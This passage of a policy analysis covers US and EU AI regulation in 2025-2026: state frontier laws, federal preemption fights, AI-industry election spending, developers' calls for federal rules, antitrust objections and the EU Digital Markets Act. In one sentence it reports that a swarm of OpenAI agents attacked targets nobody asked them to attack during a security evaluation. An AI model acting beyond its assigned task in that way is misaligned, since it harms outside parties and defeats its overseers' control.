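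Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption late in the year by attaching it to the annual defence bill, but failed. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some broadband funding. The order also called for a draft federal law to override state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

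The executive order could not cancel state laws by itself. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following summer. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, National Law Review (2026) judged congressional preemption far less likely and expected state laws to remain the compliance standard for companies.

The companies' main argument for preemption is that fifty different state laws multiply fixed compliance costs. This is reasonable for state AI laws in general, many of which cover ordinary businesses that use AI to hire people or set prices. It hardly applies to the three frontier laws, because they exempt small firms and are nearly the same. Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as "substantially harmonized" and as a national standard in practice. A federal law limited to reducing the burdens on small firms could therefore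 leave the frontier laws in place.

The moratorium went much further than was needed to fix the patchwork of state laws, since it would have lifted duties from the largest developers along with everyone else. It is a clear case of large companies seeking weaker rules, though OpenAI and Google had asked in their filings for federal action and not for this measure. The attempt at corrosive capture failed, as did the one in the French, German and Italian paper on the AI Act.

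### Election spending

Both sides then turned to elections. They worked mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs that spend on federal races report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

Leading the Future, a political committee that wants light federal regulation, started in August 2025. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that it received $50.3 million by the end of 2025. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, and the AI company Perplexity gave $100,000. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million as individuals, so the filing does not show that OpenAI itself paid for the campaign. By the end of March 2026, the committee had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which compiles FEC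 data.

Meta set up its own committees for state elections. Its vice-president for public policy, Brian Rice, justified the first by citing a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations", Quartz reported. Such committees can file with the tax authorities instead of the FEC. ProPublica, which collects those filings, lists $46 million from Meta over two years. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) gives a higher total. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, counted only $1.9 million in spending by June 2026 and described the two largest committees as dormant.

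The Public First network supports candidates who want stricter rules. Its central nonprofit, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Amodei also gave $1 million to the network's super PAC. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its gift for election work. The restriction limits election spending less than it seems to, because covering the group's other expenses frees more of its remaining money for elections. FEC data show that Public First Action passed about $24 million to the network's super PACs by the end of September.

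| Network | Main known donors | Money raised | Money spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, the Brockmans | Over $140 million by April 2026, by its own account | At least $54 million |
| Meta's committees | Meta | $65 million | $1.9 million by June 2026 |
| Public First | Anthropic, its employees, undisclosed donors | $80 million by June 2026, by its own account | Over $63 million, by its own account |

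NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), a syndicated report, is the source of the spending figures for the two federal networks. Public First's total is hard to check. Its Democratic and Republican super PACs together reported about $26 million in direct campaign spending, and a nonprofit does not have to name its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised Public First Action for sending money from undisclosed sources to super PACs, which would otherwise have to identify their donors. Critics of corporate influence have as much reason to object to this as to anything Leading the Future did.

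### The New York primary

Leading the Future chose Bores as its first major target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. He complained that the spending would deter other state legislators from regulating AI (Newsday, 2026), and that seems to have been part of the purpose. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, said that both networks were sending a signal to other politicians. He said Leading the Future was warning them that they would face consequences for regulating AI without the industry, while Public First was showing them that they would have help.

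Think Big, Leading the Future's committee for Democratic races, spent $8.16 million against Bores, according to FEC data in Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Public First's Democratic committee spent $15.03 million supporting him, according to Transformer. Smaller committees also supported him, and Rogelberg put the total on his side at $19 million.

Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won 39.1% of the vote to Bores' 34%, according to West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is "the Fight of Our Time"* (2026). The side backing Bores had spent more on AI advertising and lost, but the side opposing him did not gain a friendlier nominee. On election night, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and pledged to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores.

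The money probably did not decide the race. Observers had expected Lasher to win, and he had the support of most local party leaders and $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. The attack on Bores also cost Leading the Future a planned second gift of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew after OpenAI employees protested, NDTV Profit reported. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

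In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, as did 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. The comparison is not very informative because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, some with no record on AI. Scott Wiener was one of the winners Public First backed. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the successful candidate for governor, Byron Donalds, who then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

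### Weakened laws or workable ones

There are two accounts of how the narrower laws came about. In one, the companies defeated SB 1047, weakened the bills that followed and then praised what was left. In the other, legislators learned from its veto and wrote laws that could pass, work and last even if the industry changed its mind.

California's record gives some support to both. SB 1047 never became law, so SB 53 took nothing away from Californians, and Governor Newsom, having vetoed SB 1047, was unlikely to sign it a year later. After the veto, he asked a group of academics for advice. Their 2025 report recommended disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which went into SB 53. But the report was also favorable to outside assessment, and the legislature took audits out of the bill. Expert advice therefore explains SB 53's provisions better than it explains the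 lack of audits.

New York offers stronger evidence that companies weakened a law. Both houses of its legislature had passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, so a real alternative existed, and the governor's amendments moved it towards what the industry wanted. Matching California would justify using the same definitions and reporting forms, but it would not require cutting the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million, since companies can follow identical rules in two states that punish violations differently. The case for dropping the ban on risky releases is better, because there was no settled way to decide when a risk was unreasonable. However, the ban was the only provision that could have kept a dangerous model off the market. There is no proof that lobbying persuaded Governor Hochul to make these changes, and she also had to consider the President's threats to New York's federal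 funding. By Carpenter and Moss's standards, corrosive capture is plausible here but unproven.

Within a year of California's decision to drop audits, a large bipartisan majority in Illinois voted to require them, and two of the leading developers accepted the requirement. This makes it harder to believe that the companies had settled the matter in 2025. The narrower laws gave Illinois a text to build on, much as weak privacy laws did not prevent Maryland from passing a strong one. States can strengthen earlier laws in this way only while Congress lets them, which is why preemption mattered more to the companies than any single bill.

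## Frontier developers' requests for US federal rules in 2026

In June 2026 the federal government restricted two frontier developers without a new law. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. Without a federal statute, the companies faced state laws that might become stricter and presidential demands that might change suddenly. Leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all asked for national rules that year, and critics accused them of regulatory capture.

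### What the companies asked for

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory organisation for AI in an essay that summer, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American stockbrokers must join and fund FINRA, which writes rules for its members, inspects them and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised Hassabis's idea. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, according to a Politico report cited by Ramzanali and Lenhart.

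On 9 September OpenAI published an essay by its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, that called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four pending California bills, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026), a newsletter article hostile to such regulation. Six days later Lehane told reporters that OpenAI favoured a federal framework from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. He also supported a Senate proposal from John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. "Whatever we can get through," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. The Senate proposal would require safeguards from developers of advanced models and give the government a role in testing the models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind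 Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. OpenAI had called for licences in 2023 and opposed government approval of models in 2025, so its support for mandatory rules was its second change of direction in three years.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the most detailed requests. In June he said the government should be able to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers should slow down so that safety work could catch up. He thought this was necessary because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because during a security evaluation in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

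He proposed three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law made such agreements difficult. Governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI promised to match it.

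On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, set the essay against the coming change of control in Congress. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a critical blog post, summarises the provisions in detail:

- Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
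- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and the government could block a model's training, internal use or release.
- Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A significantly more capable model could not help to build its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days.
- An agency would set thresholds of capability and the safeguards required at each, and would block models without them even if they posed no imminent danger.

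This amounts to a licence for frontier models, and the waiting period goes further than the 2023 licensing plans.

Anthropic had already adopted some of this. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, paused general releases of new frontier models, and imposed a 14-day ban on using any new model that advances the frontier for research on later models. Critics replied that Anthropic had missed a deadline and was presenting the delay as restraint. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported three weeks earlier that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. A six-week delay is a substantial setback when American rivals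 are rarely more than a few months apart, but outsiders cannot tell whether the schedule would have slipped anyway.

### Two opposite objections to a FINRA for AI

David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, objected in August that the new body would be "self-regulatory" in name only, since it would report to the government and would test and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that the delays would let China win. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reprints these remarks with approval.

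However, Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, found little evidence that FINRA adequately polices brokers even with the SEC supervising it, as Ramzanali and Lenhart quote. It expected an AI version without such an agency to be even weaker. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, similarly concluded that self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework" but cannot replace one. FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress has built up over nearly a century, and federal courts have tied its legitimacy to the SEC's supervision. AI has no comparable body of law or agency.

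Sacks and Better Markets were describing different institutions. If Congress wrote safety requirements and gave an agency the power to approve the new body's rules, the body would be close to the regulator that Sacks opposes. A body without that backing would let developers set the standards for their own work, which would invite corrosive capture. It could also invite entry-barrier capture if a new company needed approval from a body run by its established competitors. It is therefore hard to tell from their praise what Altman, Musk and Nadella wanted, since the label covers both versions.

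Fortune (2026) answered Sacks by repeating the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to obey more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. The city still has more than 3,000 restaurants, so regulation does not always end competition. But frontier AI companies are more expensive to start than restaurants, and inspectors have no settled rules to apply to them.

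### The charge that a coordinated slowdown is a cartel

Six days after Amodei's September essay, Sacks wrote, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." Erick Erickson, a conservative commentator, devoted a Townhall column to the same accusation. He called the essay the strongest evidence, because Amodei wrote that "for antitrust reasons, it's helpful for the U.S. government to mediate" talks between the companies.

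The quotation supports Erickson's point that Amodei saw a legal problem. American courts condemn some agreements between competitors outright, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement to delay better products resembles a limit on output, whatever its purpose. One Lawfare analysis treats a coordinated pause as the most acute case of this problem, and another proposes official guidance placing good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Amodei's openness is some evidence of good faith, but it does not fully answer the charge of regulatory capture, because the protection Stigler described was also public and lawful.

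Accounts differ on what the companies requested. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* says that Amodei wanted a narrow waiver for work on safety. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Lehane said OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. He compared the talks to safety cooperation between airlines. Sacks's accusation therefore fits some of the requests but not OpenAI's public position.

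Antitrust officials were unsympathetic to an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing law already dealt with dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division earlier, said that legitimate safety work needed no exemption because the law did not prohibit it. Woodward also pointed to a 2014 policy that allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which collects these statements, notes that the policy does not settle whether companies may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases, which Amodei wanted them to discuss.

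On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry concerned safety and had begun before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack in July. So Ferguson's commission was examining the companies' safety under existing law while he opposed their request for an exemption.

Some critics of corporate power agreed with Ferguson. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse and proposed a different structure for safety talks. The legal question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a joint slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

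An agreement to slow down could save developers money, because they spend heavily to keep up with each other. Erickson puts Anthropic's losses at $10 billion to $15 billion between 2021 and 2025, and OpenAI's expected loss in 2026 at about $14 billion. But a cartel works only if outsiders cannot take its customers. HotAir notes that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released an open model in November that came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's best on one index, and that Chinese open models can be up to 30 times cheaper. American companies that slowed down on their own would give such rivals time to overtake them.

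The cartel theory therefore also requires a government barrier against Chinese models. That is plausible, since OpenAI had asked for a ban on DeepSeek's models in 2025. But nobody has produced evidence that the companies planned the slowdown and the barrier together.

Amodei's November plan would mostly avoid the antitrust problem, because a government agency would set the pace and the companies would not have to agree on it. The companies could still try to influence the agency, so capture would remain possible.

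### Audits, thresholds and waiting periods

Erickson repeats the fixed-cost argument against audits and contrasts audits with liability for harm, which grows with what a product does. He also argues that if approval depended on a model's size, Anthropic would clear the threshold and start-ups would not, but a size threshold would exempt the start-ups below it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a start-up that makes AI video tools, complained that rules aimed only at developers with large legal teams would let incumbents shut out newcomers. Such rules do not apply to small firms until they try to develop frontier models, when a long wait for approval could hurt a company with a single model much more than it would hurt Google.

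The threshold's level therefore matters, and the most serious factual claim against Anthropic concerns it. In November Amodei denied wanting to burden small firms, writing that the regulation his company supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". HotAir published the accusation that Anthropic's lobbyists had circulated a draft bill in Congress that defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. HotAir says current frontier models are trained with about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the draft's figure.

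If a developer lobbied for an unusually low threshold, that would be stronger evidence of entry-barrier capture than anything in the earlier disputes over licensing, the EU's AI Act or the state laws. But the accusation comes from a hostile source and does not by itself refute Amodei's denial. A draft that also included a revenue test like California's would still exempt small companies. Without one, it would cover firms far behind the leaders, and his denial would be hard to accept.

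The proposed waiting period, by contrast, would be a poor barrier to entry, and a company that wanted only to hold back rivals would be unlikely to have chosen it. Anthropic's own 14-day rule applies only to a model that advances the frontier. If Congress used the same test, the leading company would have to wait while its rivals caught up. The wait would also be hardest on the companies that use AI most in their research, and Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems.

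Malone News offers meat inspection as a precedent. The large Chicago packers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets that had shut out American meat on sanitary grounds. When Congress extended inspection in 1906, the packers fought mainly over who would pay for it, and the Treasury continued to pay. According to the newsletter, the law also imposed federal requirements on their smaller competitors. Frontier developers have a similar reason to want credible inspection, since public distrust of AI threatens their sales. But the packers' motives do not show that the public would have been better off without inspectors, so even if they captured the law, it may have been only what Moss and Carpenter call weak capture.

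### Evaluators and donors with ties to Anthropic

Amodei named METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, as the sort of group that could supply embedded evaluators. Sacks replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with staff from AI developers. Gyges thinks many of METR's people would fail the independence rules for company auditors.

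Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any power it has, so embedding it would look like oversight without providing any. That would be corrosive capture, whereas Sacks fears an entry barrier. The same ties would create one only if evaluators friendly to Anthropic also inspected its rivals and treated them more harshly. In November Amodei wrote that evaluators could come from the government or from organisations it licenses, and that the law should require every frontier developer to admit them. That requirement would stop a developer from withdrawing access, but it would not make the evaluators independent unless the licence excluded people with such ties.

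Erickson extends the charge to donors. He says that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both investors in Anthropic, fund groups that call for AI regulation, and that Moskovitz led the company's first large funding round. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Tallinn led that round and that Moskovitz was one of several other investors. The error is small, and both men do support such groups. But when Erickson writes that "the people who own Anthropic" fund the movement, he leaves out Amazon and Google, which have invested far more.

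Erickson also presents the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, on 8 September as part of an orchestrated campaign. Coxon had received a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation, and groups with money from a fund linked to Tallinn helped to spread his warning. Erickson adds that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill within days. Malone News, which shares Erickson's suspicions, says Sanders announced the bill five days before the resignation, and Bloomberg reported a week after the resignation that he had not yet introduced it. People who hold the same beliefs but act separately could also share donors and act at about the same time. Erickson says that Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column and reached its conclusion about capture, but this adds no evidence for that conclusion.

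Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, is an investor in Anthropic, so his criticism is harder to dismiss as a competitor's jealousy. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports that in September he warned of "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy here with the government" and criticised people close to Anthropic and OpenAI for funding groups that campaign for stricter rules. He was right about Anthropic, which helped to fund one such group, Public First Action. However, the best-documented money linked to OpenAI went to a group that opposes stricter rules, Leading the Future, to which OpenAI's president was a main donor. Lonsdale's venture firm also invests in other technology companies, whose interests may differ from Anthropic's.

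### What might happen to open models

The regulatory capture argument is strongest for open models, as it was in 2023. As opponents of SB 1047 argued, exempting small developers would not help the firms that build on these models if larger companies stopped publishing them. In July Sacks accused Anthropic of not wanting competition. He objected to its treating Chinese open models as the product of stolen intellectual property, which he said would "put a dagger through the heart of the entire American open source ecosystem". His examples, reported in *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), were the American start-ups Thinking Machines and Cursor, which had both built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

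The examples show that American firms depend on such models, but not that Anthropic made its allegations to harm those firms. Anthropic also competes directly with Chinese developers and would have a complaint against any that had copied its work.

Amodei's proposed law could reach American open models more directly. An agency that can block models without adequate safeguards would probably demand more before a developer published a model's weights, because users can remove safeguards from their own copies. Erickson names Meta as the competitor most exposed. Meta earned more than $60 billion in profit in 2025 and could pay for any audit, so its exposure would have to come from limits on publishing. Zuckerberg's reported call to Trump fits that worry and a large company's ordinary wish to avoid regulation equally well, and the account of the call is second-hand.

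### Voluntary measures and the White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Meta signed it less than a month after a report that Zuckerberg had argued against a national regulator.

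In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) explain how arrangements like this can weaken oversight. They describe two ways companies use protective technology to influence the law. Companies can avoid regulation by encrypting data, training on data that stays on users' devices, or generating artificial data, and then claiming that privacy law does not cover what they are doing. They can also redirect regulation by publishing models, running evaluations and developing methods of controlling their systems, which draws regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. These measures may give real protection and still weaken oversight. Yew and Judge's argument is about what such practices can do, so a claim about any particular case needs separate evidence.

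The accord is a plausible example, because it gave the President something to show in place of legislation. The New Republic draws a parallel with European oil companies. Before the 2021 climate talks, some of them announced plans to cut production, apparently because they feared that governments would require cuts. Governments never did, and the companies abandoned most of the plans.

Amodei's second essay fits Yew and Judge's account only in part. He hopes that Anthropic's experience will show lawmakers how pacing could work, which would give the company's practices a good chance of becoming the legal standard. But he also asks for an agency that could stop Anthropic from training a model, and a company that wanted voluntary standards to replace law would not ask for that. A better test would be how Anthropic responded if Congress proposed a duty the company did not already meet, or added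 the product liability that Erickson says the September essay lacks.

### Regulation that the companies do not write

Some critics think that AI needs regulation but that the developers should not design it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), the journalist Timothy Noah calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed and warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

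On this basis, Ramzanali and Lenhart propose that Congress create an expert agency with authority over the wider technology industry. The agency would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition, and protect personal data from surveillance and theft. They compare existing policy to badly maintained software, in which each hasty patch makes the next one harder, and they see a law for only a few frontier developers as another patch. They also distrust the restrictions of June 2026, which the President's officials imposed and lifted through private bargaining. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

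The agency would fill a gap in the developers' proposals, because none of the requests by Hassabis, OpenAI or Amodei would reduce the large technology firms' control of computing power or data. A regulator with a duty to protect competition would have a reason to check whether a safety rule shut out smaller firms, and could act against Amazon or Google as cloud suppliers as well as model developers.

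A single agency would also be a single target for lobbying, since all the large technology firms would have business before it. But so would app developers, cloud customers and privacy groups, who might push for competition as large business customers did at the FCC. The agency's aims would sometimes conflict, for example when a small competitor asked for access to data that the agency was meant to keep private. Combining both duties in one agency would make one set of officials responsible for resolving such conflicts, but would not prevent them.

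### Who would set and enforce the rules

The proposals of 2026 differ most in how much they leave to the companies.

| Proposal | Who would set the rules | Who would enforce them | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks–Schiff antitrust exemption | Congress would list the subjects that companies may discuss | Antitrust authorities, outside those subjects | Reportedly added to the annual defence bill |
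| White House accord | The President and the companies that signed | Nobody in law; outside auditors and company boards would check | Signed in September |
| FINRA for AI | An industry body, with or without a government supervisor | The same body | A proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan is revising it | Congress, with states free to be stricter | Federal and state governments | Under revision |
| Amodei's outline | Congress and a federal agency | The agency, which could block models | A proposal |
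| Ramzanali and Lenhart's agency | Congress and a new agency | The new agency | A proposal |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Congress | The federal government | A bill |

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, drafted the narrowest measure, an antitrust exemption proposed for the defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). It would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data, but would impose no requirements on anyone. The reported terms would not authorise companies to agree to slow down, so the cartel charge does not fit this bill.

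OpenAI said it favoured the federal framework in the FRONTIER Act, Trahan and Obernolte's bill. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Trahan was rewriting the bill as a federal floor, which would override only weaker state laws. She also planned to expand incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. OpenAI's response to them will be better evidence of its aims than its September essay was, because a company that mainly wants national safety rules can accept a floor, while one that mainly wants relief from state laws would find it much less useful.

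Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI, meaning systems that might escape human control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Casar answered Amodei's November essay by saying that laws are better than blog posts. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and fears that authoritarian states would build the technology first. If Congress could define what it was banning, a ban would leave the companies less discretion than any other proposal in the table. It would not raise costs for small firms whose systems are far from superintelligent. But it might preserve the leaders' position, because no challenger could overtake them by building a much more capable system.

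### Congress after the November elections

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked the new Congress for mandatory incident reports, government power to halt catastrophically risky models, and liability rules. These requests resemble Amodei's, except for liability.

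The Democrats' majorities are too small for them to legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in a full House. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for regulation. Democrats also disagree about who should be in charge of AI legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI caucus to help write bills. If Trahan goes ahead with the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, she will need Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough Republicans to override a veto.

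## Designs meant to restrain the largest firms without protecting them

Any law on frontier AI must specify whom it binds, who checks compliance, who else may take part, and who pays when something goes wrong. Each choice affects how easily the largest firms can use the law to their advantage. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from outside frontier AI: European platform regulation, Indian factories, American electricity pricing and accident law.

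### Binding only the largest firms: the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on a few very large companies, which it calls gatekeepers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes three tests:

- It has had a yearly turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the EU for three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion, and offers the same service in at least three member states.
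- That service, such as a search engine, an app store or a social network, has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- The service has had that many users in each of the last three years.

A company can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a company that falls below the thresholds. By April 2026 it had designated seven companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) for 23 services, according to its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

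The main duties took effect in March 2024. Gatekeepers must get users' consent before combining their personal data across services, and must let users take their data elsewhere. They may not use their business customers' private data to compete with those customers. Apple and Google must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers outside their app stores. Companies that control an operating system must give other companies' products access to its features, let users remove most preinstalled apps, and show users a screen for choosing a browser or search engine. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover.

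The state AI laws usually require audits and safety reports, which do not change a large firm's market position. The DMA's duties remove some of the advantages that keep competitors out. The law imposes compliance costs only on gatekeepers, so it avoids the fixed-cost objection almost entirely.

### What rivals gained

The best measurements concern browsers. Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, compared daily Firefox use in the 27 EU countries and 43 other countries from 2022 to 2025. They estimated the law's effect as the difference between the two groups' changes after March 2024.

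| Firefox use in the EU, compared with the estimate without the law | Average since March 2024 | From the 15th month |
|---|---|---|
| Apple devices | +60% | +113% |
| Android devices | +6% | +12% |
| All mobile devices | +15% | +26% |

Apple showed the choice screen to existing users, while Google showed it mainly on new devices, which probably explains much of the gap. The study has not been peer-reviewed. Its data cover only Firefox, and two of its authors work for Mozilla, which makes that browser.

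Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, estimated that the DMA reduced Google's market share only slightly, by less than 1% in search and less than 2.5% for its Chrome browser. An earlier choice screen, which the EU imposed on Microsoft in 2010, reduced Internet Explorer's share by at most 2%.

Both sets of results can be right. Firefox averaged about 4.8 million daily mobile users in the EU, which has a population of about 450 million, so it could grow by a quarter without much effect on the market. On Apple devices it competes mainly with Safari, which Vasquez Duque did not study. His draft also dates from July 2025, when the effect on Firefox was still growing. But a small competitor's growth is a poor measure of the largest firm's power, which the choice screens have done little to reduce so far.

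A different kind of rule did more in Turkey, where the authorities stopped Google from requiring or paying phone makers to install its search engine as the only default. Huawei switched to the Russian search engine Yandex, and Google's share fell by more than ten percentage points, according to research that Vasquez Duque cites. Yandex was already well known in Turkey, so the result might not repeat elsewhere. Still, the rule changed what phone makers could gain from Google, whereas a choice screen depends on millions of users changing their habits.

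Evidence on the other duties is thinner. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) reports that more than 45% of some gatekeepers' users refused to let the company combine their data, and up to 90% refused in some situations. The Commission's *DMA Review* lists three app stores that have opened on Apple's devices and about 40 developers that use the new access to data. These are openings for small companies, but the Commission does not say how much business they have won. Akesson and colleagues cite a study of online maps that found little sign that Google's rivals gained visitors after Google changed its search results to comply.

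### Evasive compliance and the 2026 review

A gatekeeper can follow the wording of a duty while defeating its purpose. Apple's first choice screen let users postpone the decision, and on most Android phones Chrome stayed in the row of favourite apps even after the user had picked another browser. The Commission opened an investigation of Apple in March 2024, and Apple later removed the option to postpone and showed the screen again to people who still used Safari. Akesson and colleagues' monthly estimates imply that the effect on Firefox stayed between about 50% and 60% for most of 2024, then reached 98% by the 13th month. The timing suggests that the redesign mattered, though other things may have changed too.

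Access to operating systems has been slower. Apple received 102 requests from other companies between May and December 2025, and its 2026 compliance report lists solutions for 22. Google had received 57 by March 2026 and had released no solution for any of them. Some requests may have been impractical or unsafe, so these figures are not proof of bad faith.

In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting what app developers could tell customers about outside offers. It fined Meta €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users either let it combine their data or pay for a subscription. Each fine was less than 0.2% of the company's yearly revenue, compared with a maximum of 10%. Both companies appealed and also changed their terms.

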